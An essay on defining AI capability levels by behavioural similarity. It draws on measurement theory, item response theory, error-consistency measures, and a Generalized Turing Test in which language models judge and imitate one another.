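# Defining AI capability levels by behavioural similarity, without a hidden trait

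## What it means to define a level by behaviour

A capability level is a grade for what an AI system can do. Developers, outside testers and governments use these grades to compare systems and to decide, among other things, which safeguards a system needs before release. Here, "system" means a trained model together with the prompts, tools and surrounding software it is tested with. The same model with better tools is a different system and may well belong at a different level.

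When a level is defined by behaviour, two systems are at the same level if they behave alike on a stated set of tests, within a stated tolerance (the largest difference in behaviour that the tester is prepared to overlook). The level is the class of systems that behave alike in this way. This definition does not use a hidden trait, which statisticians call a latent variable. A hidden trait here would be an ability that nobody observes directly but that explains a system's test results, much as people take a pupil's mathematical ability to explain the pupil's marks. If levels were defined by such a trait, two systems would be at the same level when they had the same amount of it.

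The answers can disagree about a particular pair. Take ten tasks, five in programming and five in chemistry. One system solves all the programming tasks and none of the chemistry; another does the reverse. Both score five out of ten. A tester who reads the score as an amount of one hidden ability will put them at the same level, while a tester who compares them task by task will find that they differ on all ten. (A behavioural comparison of total scores alone would put them together again, so a great deal depends on which comparison the tester chooses.)

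### Sameness and separate classes

The behavioural answer only works if "alike" sorts systems into classes that do not run into one another. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, a survey for mathematical psychologists, set out the conditions. Write A ~ B for "A and B are alike". The relation is

- reflexive if A ~ A for every A;
- symmetric if B ~ A whenever A ~ B;
- transitive if A ~ C whenever A ~ B and B ~ C.

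A relation with all of these properties is an equivalence relation, and the equivalence class of A is the set of everything that stands in that relation to A. Suppes and Zinnes give the example "born in the same state". Among people born in the United States, Abraham Lincoln's equivalence class is everyone born in Kentucky, and each person belongs to exactly one class.

To prove that such classes never partly overlap, suppose the class of A and the class of B share a member C. Let D be any member of A's class. Then D ~ A and A ~ C, so D ~ C. Since C ~ B, it follows that D ~ B, so D also belongs to B's class. All of A's class therefore lies inside B's, and the same argument with A and B swapped shows that all of B's class lies inside A's. Two classes that share a member are therefore the same class. Every object belongs to at least one class, its own, because the relation is reflexive.

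Without transitivity, the argument fails at its first step. Suppose three systems solve 60%, 64% and 68% of a set of tasks, and call two systems alike if they differ by no more than five percentage points. The first is like the second and the second is like the third, but the first and third are eight points apart. Grouping each system with those like it produces three different, overlapping groups: the first and second, all three, and the second and third. There is then no good way to say which level the second system is on. Suppes and Zinnes warn that "seems alike" often fails to be transitive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that physical comparisons, too, establish only approximate equality.

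### Weights on a balance

Levels run from lower to higher, so separate classes become levels only once they are put in order. A balance with two pans is the standard illustration of how to do this without first positing a quantity. Giordani and Mari (2023), in *On the interpretation of the measurement equation*, recount two rules that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave for it. If two objects balance, they are equal in weight, and if they don't, the one on the pan that goes down is heavier. The first rule sorts objects into classes and the second orders those classes, without mentioning grams or a theory of gravity.

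Carnap was free to choose the rules, but that didn't ensure they would work. Giordani and Mari stress that nothing guarantees in advance that balancing or outweighing is transitive. Either could fail to be transitive on a sticky balance, and one finds out by weighing things.

Carl Hempel, another philosopher of science, put the idea in general form in 1952, under the name "quasi-series". A quasi-series needs a relation of sameness, which must be an equivalence relation, and a relation of precedence, which must be transitive. For any two objects, exactly one of these must hold: the first precedes the second, the second precedes the first, or they are the same. Suppes and Zinnes derive from these conditions that an order of objects yields an order of classes. Suppose p outweighs r, and q balances with p. If q balanced with r, then p would balance with r too, which it does not. If r outweighed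 q, then p would also outweigh q, but p and q balance. So q must outweigh r. Any member of a class can therefore stand in for any other, and the classes themselves can be ranked.

The last of Hempel's conditions is the hardest for AI systems to meet. The programmer and the chemist in the earlier example perform differently from task to task, yet neither clearly ranks above the other. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, lists this among the main obstacles to measuring AI, because a system may excel at some tasks and lag on others, in which case a single scale from less to more capable might not exist.

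Philosophers call concepts like "heavier than" comparative concepts. In *Komparative Begriffe*, Tegtmeier (1981) described Carnap's and Hempel's account of them as the prevailing one before attacking it. He objected, among other things, that the account is purely formal. On this account, whether a concept counts as comparative depends on the results of applying it, so "heavier than" would stop being a comparative concept if the world changed in certain ways. That sounds odd for weight but seems about right for AI capability. Whether "more capable than" orders a collection of systems depends on which systems are in it, and a new release with an unusual mix of strengths could upset an order that had held until then.

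### From ordered classes to numbers

People usually want a level to have a number as well as a rank. In the representational theory of measurement, which Suppes did much to found, researchers first observe relations among objects and then ask whether numbers can represent those relations. Perrier's July 2025 paper proposes a measurement theory for AI on this basis, drawing also on statistics and the science of physical standards. The relation it uses is "is at least as capable as". A scale is then a function φ that gives each system a number, such that A is at least as capable as B exactly when φ(A) ≥ φ(B). Systems that are alike get the same number.

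Finding such numbers is easy once the order exists. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, gives a method for rankings without ties, which applies here because no two classes tie. The first class gets any positive number, say 1. The second gets a half more (1.5) if it ranks higher, or half the first number (0.5) if it ranks lower. A class that falls between two others gets the average of their numbers, so a third class between 1 and 1.5 gets 1.25, and so on. Suppes and Zinnes prove that such numbers exist for every quasi-series with finitely many classes, which covers any collection of AI systems that anyone will test.

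It is just as easy to read too much into these numbers. The numbers 1, 7 and 400 show the order of those three classes as well as 1, 1.25 and 1.5 do. The more freely other numbers could have been used instead, the less information the chosen ones carry. The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens classified scales on this principle in 1946. The AI examples in the last column are Perrier's.

| Scale | Changes that lose no information | Familiar example | Example from AI |
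|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Blood group | Type of model architecture |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Mohs hardness of minerals, 1 to 10 | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | A hypothetical capability score from item response theory |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Mass in kilograms | Training time or energy use |

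The zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary, so an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, and the ratio is no longer two. Equal differences in Celsius, however, remain equal in Fahrenheit. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful, so equal gaps between them need not represent equal differences.

Equivalence classes alone form a nominal scale, and ordered classes form an ordinal one. Going beyond an ordinal scale for weight requires another operation, such as putting two objects on one pan to see whether they balance a third, which gives addition a physical meaning. *Measurement scales in natural language* (Solt, 2014), a review of how linguists treat words like "tall", describes the same limit. On a view that goes back to the philosopher M. J. Cresswell, Anna's degree of height is the set of individuals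 who are as tall as Anna. Such sets are enough to explain "taller than", but explaining "twice as tall" also requires an operation like stacking one person on top of another and an object chosen as the unit. AI systems have no agreed counterpart to stacking, so a tester who has only sorted them into ordered classes can say that one is at a higher level than another, but not yet how much higher.

Suppes and Zinnes discuss plain test scores, such as 70 correct answers out of 100. Such a score is a valid count of correct answers, and counting gives what measurement theorists call an absolute scale, which has no unit to choose. But the count doesn't necessarily measure anything else. In their view, mental tests of this kind are useful only if they predict something important, such as success at college. The same seems true of a score on an AI benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme),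 at least until somebody shows that the score reflects an order among systems.

### The hidden trait as a formula

The hidden-trait answer has a precise form as well. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations and which Perrier recommends as one tool for AI, is a family of models in which the chance of solving a task depends on the test-taker and the task through a formula such as

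P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ (theta) is the system's amount of the hidden trait, and b is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The task's discrimination, a, is normally positive and determines how sharply the chance of success rises as θ passes b. The expression exp(x) means e to the power x, where e is about 2.718. If θ equals b, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so a task's difficulty is the amount of the trait at which a system has an even chance of success.

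For a task with b = 1 and a = 1.5, the exponent for a system with θ = 2 is −1.5 × (2 − 1) = −1.5. Since exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, the system's chance of success is 1/1.22, or about 82%. For a system with θ = 0, the exponent is +1.5. Since exp(1.5) is about 4.48, its chance of success is 1/5.48, or about 18%.

Analysts can't measure θ directly, so they estimate it by finding the values of θ, a and b that best fit a record of which systems solved which tasks. The results don't determine those values completely. Adding 10 to every θ and every b leaves each difference θ − b unchanged, and doubling every θ and every b while halving every a leaves the product a(θ − b) unchanged. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as with Celsius, which is why such a score is in the interval row of the table. An interval scale gives more information than an ordinal one, and the extra information here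 comes from assuming that the formula is true.

If the model is true, the two answers sort systems identically. Systems with equal θ have equal chances on every task, and because P always rises with θ when a is positive, systems with equal chances on even one task have equal θ. The model is false for the programmer and the chemist. In its simplest version, where a is the same for all tasks, the estimate of θ depends only on how many tasks a system solved, so both get the same value because they solved the same number. But that version also implies that if one task is easier than another for one system, it is easier for every system, and the tasks that are easy for the programmer are the hard ones for the chemist.

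### Whether a property is only a class of objects

Defining a level by tests brings the behavioural answer close to operationalism, the view that the procedure for measuring a concept fixes what the concept means. The physicist Percy Bridgman gave its best-known statement in 1927: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Taken strictly, length measured by ruler and length measured by timed light pulses are two concepts, "length-1" and "length-2", although Bridgman allowed them to share a name as long as their results agree within experimental error. An operationalist about AI would likewise treat each benchmark as defining a separate capability.

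Philosophers largely gave up the strict version. Hempel objected that it multiplies concepts when science needs simple and systematic theories. It also makes every procedure automatically reliable, since a procedure cannot mismeasure the concept it defines. Tegtmeier makes a similar point against Carnap and Hempel, that people do overrule the result of a comparison when they have theoretical grounds to distrust it. AI testers do this whenever they discard a score because the answers had leaked into the training data. The behavioural definition can allow for this if the stated tests require tasks that are new to the system. It also claims less than Bridgman did, because it defines only "same level on these tests" and leaves open whether "capability" means anything more.

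Metrologists, who study measurement, have their own version of this disagreement, even about length. Somebody measures a rod and reports that its length is 1.25 metres. In the representational tradition, as Giordani and Mari describe it, the report means that a scale assigns the number 1.25 to the rod, and one need only believe in rods, numbers and the results of comparing rods. A particular length can then be identified with a class of equally long objects. In the older, classical tradition, the rod's length is a real property, and "1.25 metres" is another description of that property.

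Mari (2025), in *Interpreting the basic evaluation equation as an ontological stance*, a talk in Oslo, describes a trade-off between the class view and the property view. The class view requires belief in fewer things but makes some interpretations awkward. For example, Hooke's law, which relates a spring's extension to the force on it, is hard to see as a law about equivalence classes of objects. The property view requires belief in more things but gives shorter answers, such as that a metre is a length. Giordani and Mari favour the property view because real measurement relies on idealised models. No actual rod is a perfect cylinder with one exact length, and they find it easier to explain how a measurer moves between the rod and the model if both have lengths.

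In *Founding properties on measurement*, Masolo ties properties to calibrated measuring systems and takes no side on whether properties exist independently. He raises a different objection to the class view: two different properties can have exactly the same instances. If a programming test and a chemistry test happened to pick out the same twenty systems, there would be one class, but most people would still want to speak of two abilities. The defender of classes can answer that a level includes its tests by definition, which distinguishes the two abilities. Philosophers of physics have a parallel dispute over mass. Comparativists keep only the mass relations between bodies, to keep their theory simple. In *The squared mass ratios puzzle for comparativism*, Tricard replies that they then have trouble telling a world apart from a copy in which every mass ratio is squared.

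It is unsettled which of the two views fits AI capability. Perrier adopts what he calls methodological realism. He assumes as a hypothesis that AI systems have stable hidden attributes, and counts consistent and predictive measurements as evidence for them. Mari is sympathetic to real properties, but he ended the Oslo talk by asking whether they are a safer assumption in physics than for psychological and social properties, which are in some sense constructed. AI capability looks closer to the psychological and social group. Systems can still be sorted into levels without an answer, because Giordani and Mari regard the two traditions as largely compatible in operation, and on either view someone has to choose the tests and make the comparisons.

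## Choosing what counts as behaving alike

Choosing a comparison mostly means deciding which differences in behaviour to ignore. Suppose three systems, X, W and Y, each attempt the same ten tasks. X and W both solve tasks 1 to 6 and fail the rest. Y solves tasks 5 to 10 and fails tasks 1 to 4. All three score six out of ten, but whether they count as behaving alike depends on the relation the tester uses. The five candidate relations below run from strictest to loosest.

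| A and B are alike if they have | Meaning | X and W | X and Y | Possible classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same output distribution | For every input, each possible output is as probable from A as from B | Apart, unless they also write identically | Apart | No fixed limit |
| The same solved set | A and B solve exactly the same tasks | Together | Apart | 1,024 |
| The same success rate at each difficulty | In each band of difficulty, A and B solve the same share of tasks | Together | Depends on the bands | 36, with two bands of five tasks |
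| The same total score | A and B solve the same number of tasks | Together | Together | 11 |
| Total scores within a tolerance | The scores of A and B differ by no more than a stated amount | Together | Together | None guaranteed, because groups can overlap |

Systems that are alike by one of these relations are alike by all the looser ones. (This assumes that "solved" refers to a system's chance of success on a task, since luck on a single run can make even identical systems look different.)

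### Identical behaviour

The strictest relation has a precedent in the theory of computing. In 1956 Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a finite automaton, a simple machine with a finite number of internal states. Each state shows an output, and each input symbol moves the machine to a next state. The experimenter feeds in symbols and writes down the outputs but can't see the states. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, rebuild the theory using only such responses.

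Suppose a lamp has one button and four internal states, and each press moves it to the next state in a circle. The light is off in the first and third states and on in the second and fourth. Anyone pressing the button sees the light alternate, and no number of presses will reveal whether the lamp started in its first state or its third. Two states are equivalent in this sense if every string of inputs produces the same string of outputs from both. Because having the same output strings is a transitive relation, this is an equivalence relation, and an experimenter can merge each class of equivalent states into one.

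The merged machine also needs a rule for its next state. Suppose p and q are equivalent and both receive the same input. The states that follow must also be equivalent, because if an experiment distinguished them, adding that input to the start of the experiment would distinguish p and q. All members of a class therefore move to the same class for a given input, and the lamp reduces to two states. No smaller machine can have the same behaviour, because two different classes would have to share a state and would then respond identically to every experiment, which would make them the same class. Calude and colleagues also prove that any other machine of this minimum size with the same behaviour is the same machine with its states renamed.

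Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so comparing their behaviour means comparing probabilities. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao and colleagues, does this with a statistical test. To find out which model a commercial service is running, an auditor draws answers from a reference model and from the service, then tests whether their output distributions, P and Q, are equal. *DiFR* (2025) describes a later alternative by Zhu and colleagues. In this test, the auditor draws one answer per prompt from the service and typically a hundred from the reference model, then checks whether the service's answers rank among the reference model's as they would if P and Q were equal. Tests like these can show that P and Q differ, but if they find no difference, the auditor may have drawn too few answers.

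This relation is much too fine for capability. Two copies of a model solve the same tasks even if one is instructed to begin every answer with "Certainly", yet their output distributions are completely different. Allowing a tolerance on the probabilities hardly helps. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (2019) defines two language models as consistent on a text if, at every point in it, the probabilities they give to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) differ by at most t. The instructed copy gives "Certainly" a probability near 1 as its first word and the other may give it a probability near 0, so even a very large t separates them.

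That tolerance is also not transitive. *Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (2022), which extends Moore's kind of merging to machines with random outputs, avoids the problem by sorting probabilities into fixed bins and treating distributions in the same bins as equal. This gives an equivalence relation, but the two copies would still fall into different classes because of "Certainly". Any relation on raw outputs would put nearly every commercial system in a class of its own.

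### From answers to scores

A grader that marks each answer right or wrong ignores style, at least when it works properly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a study of models from 21 providers, Chen (2026) first used a program that extracted an answer by its first letter. The program misjudged models that write at length, and the accuracy it measured for one of them, Llama-4-Maverick, was off by 26 percentage points. Style therefore affected the scores until Chen re-graded every output.

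With reliable grading, the tester can compare the sets of tasks that systems solve. Each task is either solved or not, so ten tasks allow 1,024 different solved sets, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰. On a benchmark of realistic size, most systems would again be alone in their class. Grouping systems by total score instead makes the classes very broad. On ten tasks, 210 different solved sets give a score of six, and all of them fall into one class with X, W and Y.

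Whether that matters depends on what the level is for. If tasks 9 and 10 are steps in a cyberattack, a regulator needs to know that Y can do them and X can't, but somebody choosing a general assistant may not care.

Classing systems by their success rates at each level of difficulty makes the result depend on who decides what is difficult, which weakens an otherwise sensible-looking compromise. Suppose X solves tasks 1 to 6, and Y solves task 1 and tasks 6 to 10. If tasks 1 to 5 are rated easy and 6 to 10 hard, X solves all the easy tasks and one hard one, while Y solves one easy task and all the hard ones, so they fall in different classes. If instead the odd-numbered tasks are rated easy and the even-numbered ones hard, X and Y each solve three of the five tasks in both bands, so they fall in the same class even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

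A tolerance on total score is the loosest choice, and testers have good reason to want one because a difference of one task in a hundred rarely means much. However, the resulting relation is not transitive. With a tolerance of five points, the earlier scores of 60% and 64% count as alike, as do 64% and 68%, but 60% and 68% do not. Two gaps of at most five points guarantee only that the overall gap is at most ten. Every true distance gives this kind of additive guarantee, which Belanche (2012), in *Understanding (dis)similarity measures*, treats as one of several forms of transitivity. It is weaker than the form that separate classes require.

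### Comparing errors

Comparing total scores ignores which tasks each system solved, while comparing sets of solved tasks counts two systems as alike only if the sets are identical. Several measures of similarity fall between these two. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" systems, which match people's accuracy, from "human-like" ones, which have similar errors and uncertainties. The measures follow this distinction, which also applies between two AI systems. For example, X and Y are equally accurate but do not behave alike.

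Counting the tasks on which two systems agree is a poor measure, because accurate systems agree a great deal by chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two observers who are each right 95% of the time and whose errors are independent. They still agree, in the sense of being both right or both wrong, on 90.5% of items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency:

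κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For systems with accuracies a and b, the expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A κ (kappa) of 1 means that they succeed and fail on the same items, and 0 means that they agree as often as expected by chance. In the ten-task example, the expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 for every pair. X and W agree on all ten tasks, so their κ is 1. X and Y agree only on tasks 5 and 6, much less often than two unrelated systems with the same scores would, so their κ is (0.2 − 0.52) / 0.48, or about −0.67.

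Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and image-recognition networks. In one experiment, each of 1,280 images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network that its developers had modelled on the primate visual system, made mistakes much more like ResNet-50's than like people's, with a κ of 0.711 between the two networks. *LAION-C* (2025), which used different images, reports somewhat closer agreement between people and more recent vision models, with values from 0.15 to 0.45.

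Two systems can have high error consistency and still work differently inside. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of quicksort and mergesort, two sorting algorithms that always return the same list by different methods. This is not a drawback for behavioural levels, because they aren't defined by the methods a system uses.

A mismatch in accuracy is a bigger problem. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that such a mismatch limits how high κ can be. If one system solves 95% of tasks and another solves 60%, all of which the first also solves, they agree on 65% of tasks. The agreement expected by chance is 59%, so κ is only about 0.15, the highest value those accuracies allow. If exactly one system is perfect, κ is 0 whatever the other does, and if both are perfect, κ is undefined. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*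 (2025) concludes that gaps in accuracy explain at least part of the low values between people and networks in earlier work. A low κ between a strong system and a weak one is therefore weak evidence that their strengths differ in kind. The measure is most useful for distinguishing systems whose scores are already close.

Error consistency also treats any two wrong answers as agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) changes this in CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), a measure for multiple-choice questions. CAPA keeps the same form of formula but defines observed agreement as the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. Two models that confidently choose different wrong options therefore count as disagreeing.

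Because CAPA uses the probabilities, a relation of the form "CAPA above some cut-off" may not be reflexive. Suppose a model gives the right option 51% and the wrong one 49% on every two-option question. Its observed agreement with itself is 0.51² + 0.49², which is exactly the agreement expected by chance, so its CAPA with itself is zero. Goel and colleagues offer a version for cases without probabilities that avoids this problem because it counts only the option chosen.

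Their main finding about similarity is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They studied 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, dividing the models into five groups by accuracy and comparing each model with those in its group from other developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend, and also finds more agreement on wrong answers between models from the same developer. In Chen's newer results, on 15 models from 2026 and a mixture of benchmarks, the average correlation between two models' errors was likewise higher within a developer's family (0.53) than across families (0.46). If stronger models do fail on the same items, models with equal scores near the top of a benchmark differ less in which items they fail than models with equal scores in the middle.

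*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, the best of which answered 90.5% of the questions correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so other models correctly answered most of the questions the best one missed. Yet when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Flawed questions may explain some of this agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which found confident wrong answers shared by GPT-4.1 and Claude models, lists such questions among the possible causes, along with shared training biases and misconceptions.

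All these measures compare two systems at a time, which leaves out part of how a group behaves. Chen found that all 67 models in the larger pool failed on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% rests on only 17 problems, but Chen also proves that groups with the same accuracies and pairwise correlations can differ in how often every member fails at once.

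### Indistinguishable to a chosen judge

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) proposes defining intelligence by indistinguishability. A system receives examples of some concept and produces new ones. Judges, which may be people or programs, score every item between 0 and 1. A fixed rule, such as averaging, combines each judge's scores into one result for the originals and one for the new items. The system is "ε-intelligent" for that concept if no judge's two results differ by more than the tolerance ε (epsilon). This becomes the Turing test when the concept is human conversation and the judges are people. Intelligence in this sense is specific to a concept, and Ng mentions homing pigeons that learned to classify breast-cancer slides with up to 95% accuracy.

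Ng compares a system's output with examples, but the same formula can compare two systems, and then it covers most of the table above. Let the items be tasks paired with answers, and let the rule be averaging. If the only judge is a grader that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, two systems are alike when their total scores are within ε. With a separate grader for each task, they are alike when their success rates on every single task are within ε. If every conceivable judge is allowed and ε is zero, only identical outputs will do. Choosing a relation is then the same thing as choosing judges and a tolerance. (Asking one system to imitate another is a related test of likeness.)

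The proposal seems to depend too heavily on that choice to work as a definition of intelligence. If the examples are answers by human experts, a judge that can recognise better answers will mark down a system for surpassing the experts. Taking "correct solutions" as the concept avoids this problem, but then the definition depends mostly on what counts as correct. Ng acknowledges that the choice is not trivial, and suggests that concepts become prominent because they serve human needs. Ng's point about resolution is easier to accept: a judge's margin of error must be smaller than ε, so judges can't verify performance that far exceeds their ability to assess it.

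### What the tester has to write down

"A and B are at the same level" is an incomplete statement until the tester has recorded several choices.

- The system tested. The record should name the model version, prompts and tools, as well as the surrounding software, which can change scores considerably. Observed behaviour can understate what a system is able to do, so the record describes what this arrangement did and sets no upper limit on the model.
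- The task set, including the answer format and the grader. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without the multiple-choice options, the share that every model missed rose to 12.7%. The answer key needs checking too. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony and moral judgement, and on average their answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time.
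- The number of attempts, and how many must succeed. Suppose a system has a 90% chance on each of ten tasks. Two single runs of that same system will produce identical solved sets only about 14% of the time. And a system with a 30% chance on a task will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time, so "solved" means little without this number.
- The budget of time, computing and money for each attempt. Two systems may be alike with ten minutes per task and far apart with ten hours, if only one of them makes use of the extra time.
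- The tolerance, and the quantity to which it applies. It has to suit the test. On ten equally weighted tasks, scores move in steps of ten percentage points, so a tolerance of five points is the same as demanding equal scores.

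## Letting systems judge each other by imitation

The task set is usually the hardest part of a test to choose and defend. An imitation game removes the need for one by letting the systems question each other. In Alan Turing's 1950 game, a human judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is which. In the Generalized Turing Test, which Mitropolsky and colleagues proposed in May 2026, AI systems play every role.

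To find out whether A can imitate B, the experimenter makes B the judge. B talks to an unknown partner, which is either A, instructed to behave like B, or another copy of B, each with probability 1/2. B may ask anything and must then answer "same" or "different". A passes, written A ≥ B, if B answers correctly with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is the tolerance.

Let q be the probability that B accepts a real copy of itself, and f the probability that it accepts A. Then

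P(B is right) = ½q + ½(1 − f) = ½ + ½(q − f)

B's advantage over guessing is ½(q − f), and A passes if that advantage is at most the tolerance ε. If B accepts 80% of its own copies and 50% of A's imitations, its advantage is 0.15, so A passes when ε is 0.2 but not when it is 0.1.

Two systems A and B are alike if each can pass for the other, meaning A ≥ B and B ≥ A. If ≥ is reflexive and transitive, this sorts systems into equivalence classes. If A and B are alike, and so are B and C, then A ≥ B and B ≥ C give A ≥ C, while C ≥ B and B ≥ A give C ≥ A, so A and C are alike too. The classes are also partially ordered, because a system ranks above another if it can pass for the other but the other can't pass for it. If neither can pass for the other, neither ranks above the other. Nobody has to write a task or an answer key, or assume a hidden trait.

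Reflexivity is a fairly safe assumption, much safer than transitivity. B can't tell two copies of itself apart, unless the instruction to act like B changes how B behaves.

### Why imitation does not carry over

Suppose C, as a judge, always asks for a chess move, and B plays well enough to pass. B, as a judge, asks only for poems. A writes poems just like B's but can't play chess. A then passes against B, and B passes against C, but A fails against C. This happens because the judge changes from one comparison to the next, and passing against a judge that asks easy questions doesn't mean a system can pass against one that asks hard questions.

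The team's main theorem deals with this by assuming that B, when it judges, sometimes uses C's test. B would ask its partner to imitate C and then question it as C would, chess included. Suppose A ≥ B at tolerance α and B ≥ C at tolerance β. The theorem also requires that

- B, as a judge, starts such a game about C with probability at least ζ (zeta), whoever its partner is, a property that the team calls being "Turing recursive";
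- B can imitate C as a judge as well as a partner, so that its messages in that role have nearly the same distribution as C's own, with a difference of at most γ, whatever the conversation so far;
- A, with probability at least 1 − δ, imitates C no worse when told to do so directly than when told to imitate B imitating C;
- B does no worse than guess in the games where it does not bring in C.

It follows that A ≥ C at tolerance

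ε = α/ζ + β + γ + δ

The terms come from replacing the players one at a time. B's advantage over A, averaged over all games, is at most α. At least a share ζ of those games are about C, and B does no worse than guessing in the others, so its advantage in the games about C is at most α/ζ. In those games B judges in place of C, and putting the real C there adds at most γ. The genuine partner is B imitating C. C can tell this imitation from itself by at most β, so replacing it with C adds at most β. The impostor is A imitating B imitating C, and letting A imitate C directly adds at most δ.

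With α = 0.01, ζ = 0.2 and 0.02 for each of β, γ and δ, the result is 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11. With these values, if B is right about A at most 51% of the time and C is right about B at most 52% of the time, then C is right about A at most 61% of the time. The result depends heavily on ζ. If ζ were 0.02, α/ζ alone would be 0.5, which is the largest possible advantage, so the theorem would not limit C's accuracy at all. None of the models in the team's experiments started games about other models in this way, so the theorem offers little reassurance about current systems.

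Even for systems that did, the tolerance would grow with each system added to a chain. Suppose a system Z passes against A at tolerance 0.01, with ζ, γ and δ as before. A ≥ C holds only at 0.11, which replaces β, so Z ≥ C holds at 0.05 + 0.11 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.20. Each further system adds 0.09, and with eight systems in the chain the bound exceeds 0.5.

Separate classes require that whenever A ≥ B and B ≥ C hold at some tolerance, A ≥ C holds at the same tolerance. The bound is never less than α + β, so it guarantees this only if the tolerance is exactly zero and the other conditions hold perfectly, which no finite number of games could establish. The theorem therefore does not produce levels by itself. The team also proves a simpler result for systems whose output distributions are close in every context, regardless of the judge. In that result the tolerances just add up, but the requirement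 is about as strict as the identical-output relation that put nearly every commercial system in a class of its own.

### Nine models and 2,160 games

The team tried the test on nine language models: two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6), two from Mistral (Mistral Large and Ministral 8B), and GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Every model judged every model, including itself, giving 81 ordered pairs. Pairs within a small group of frontier models played 40 games each and the others played 25, or 2,160 games in total. The judge could send up to 40 messages before answering.

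The team used the results to calculate each model's Turing Score, which is the model's chance of succeeding when its opponent and role are chosen at random. Half the score comes from fooling judges and half from judging. The ranking broadly agreed with three outside leaderboards (the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, LiveBench and Arena), with the frontier models near the top.

This is some evidence that the game picks up capability, but it isn't very strong. The nine models range from a small one that can run on a laptop to some of the best of early 2026, and most sensible tests would rank the weakest below the strongest. A sensible ranking also doesn't show that the pairwise relation is transitive, because models can be ranked overall even when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

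The pairwise relation did much worse. At ε = 0, A ≥ C held in just under 60% of all chains in which A ≥ B and B ≥ C.

If a judge plays n games against copies of itself and n against an imitator, the standard error of its measured advantage is at most ¼√(2/n). That is about 0.07 for 25 games and 0.06 for 40, so a 95% interval can extend 0.14 or 0.11 on either side, when the largest possible advantage is 0.5. Setting ε to zero makes sampling error a bigger problem, because a judge that truly can't tell an imitator from itself has a real advantage of exactly zero, and its measured advantage will be above zero in nearly half of all experiments.

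A rough calculation indicates the size of the effect. If no judge had any real advantage, all nine models would pass against one another and the relation would be perfectly transitive. But if every pair played 25 games and judges accepted about half of their partners, only about 70% of the chains would hold in the measured results. If every judge instead had a real advantage of 0.03, meaning it was right 53% of the time, the share would fall to about 59%, close to what the team found.

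So noise could explain most of the failures, and conceivably all of them. But some may be real, because the nine models were clearly not all interchangeable, and a change of judge can cause failures like the one in the chess example. The experiment is too small to distinguish real failures from noise. Reducing the largest standard error to 0.01 would take 1,250 games per pair, or about 101,000 games in all.

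Raising the tolerance ε lets more pairs pass, until every model passes against every other. The relation is then transitive, but it puts all models in one class, so it cannot distinguish capability levels.

### Judges that can't tell

A ≥ B can mean either that A is a good imitator or that B is a bad judge. A judge that always answers "different" accepts nobody, so q and f are both zero. Its advantage is therefore zero, and every system passes against it. The same happens with a judge that always answers "same".

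Many models are poor judges, at least when the task is to recognise their own finished text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues showed ten models a thousand passages of about 500 words, a tenth of them by each model, and asked each model whether it had written them. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 72.3%. GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek and Qwen almost never answered "yes", even for their own text, while GLM-4.5 did so for nearly half the passages. However, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier results as mixed, with some models clearly better than chance.

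A judge in the Generalized Turing Test can ask questions, but it may lack an internal cue that seems to help models recognise their own messages. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that 13 of 25 open-weight models internally mark messages as belonging to their own role in a conversation, and that no model recognised its own messages without this mark. In the imitation game, a copy's messages come from the other side of the conversation, so they presumably lack the mark, leaving the judge with only their content to go on.

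The team tried a version with a third system, D, as the judge. D is told which model is the target, B, and must decide whether its partner is B or A imitating B. Four models took turns as D, with ten games for each combination of judge, imitator and target. Each score below is the average of two rates: how often the judge accepted a model's imitations of others, and how often it rejected others' imitations of that model.

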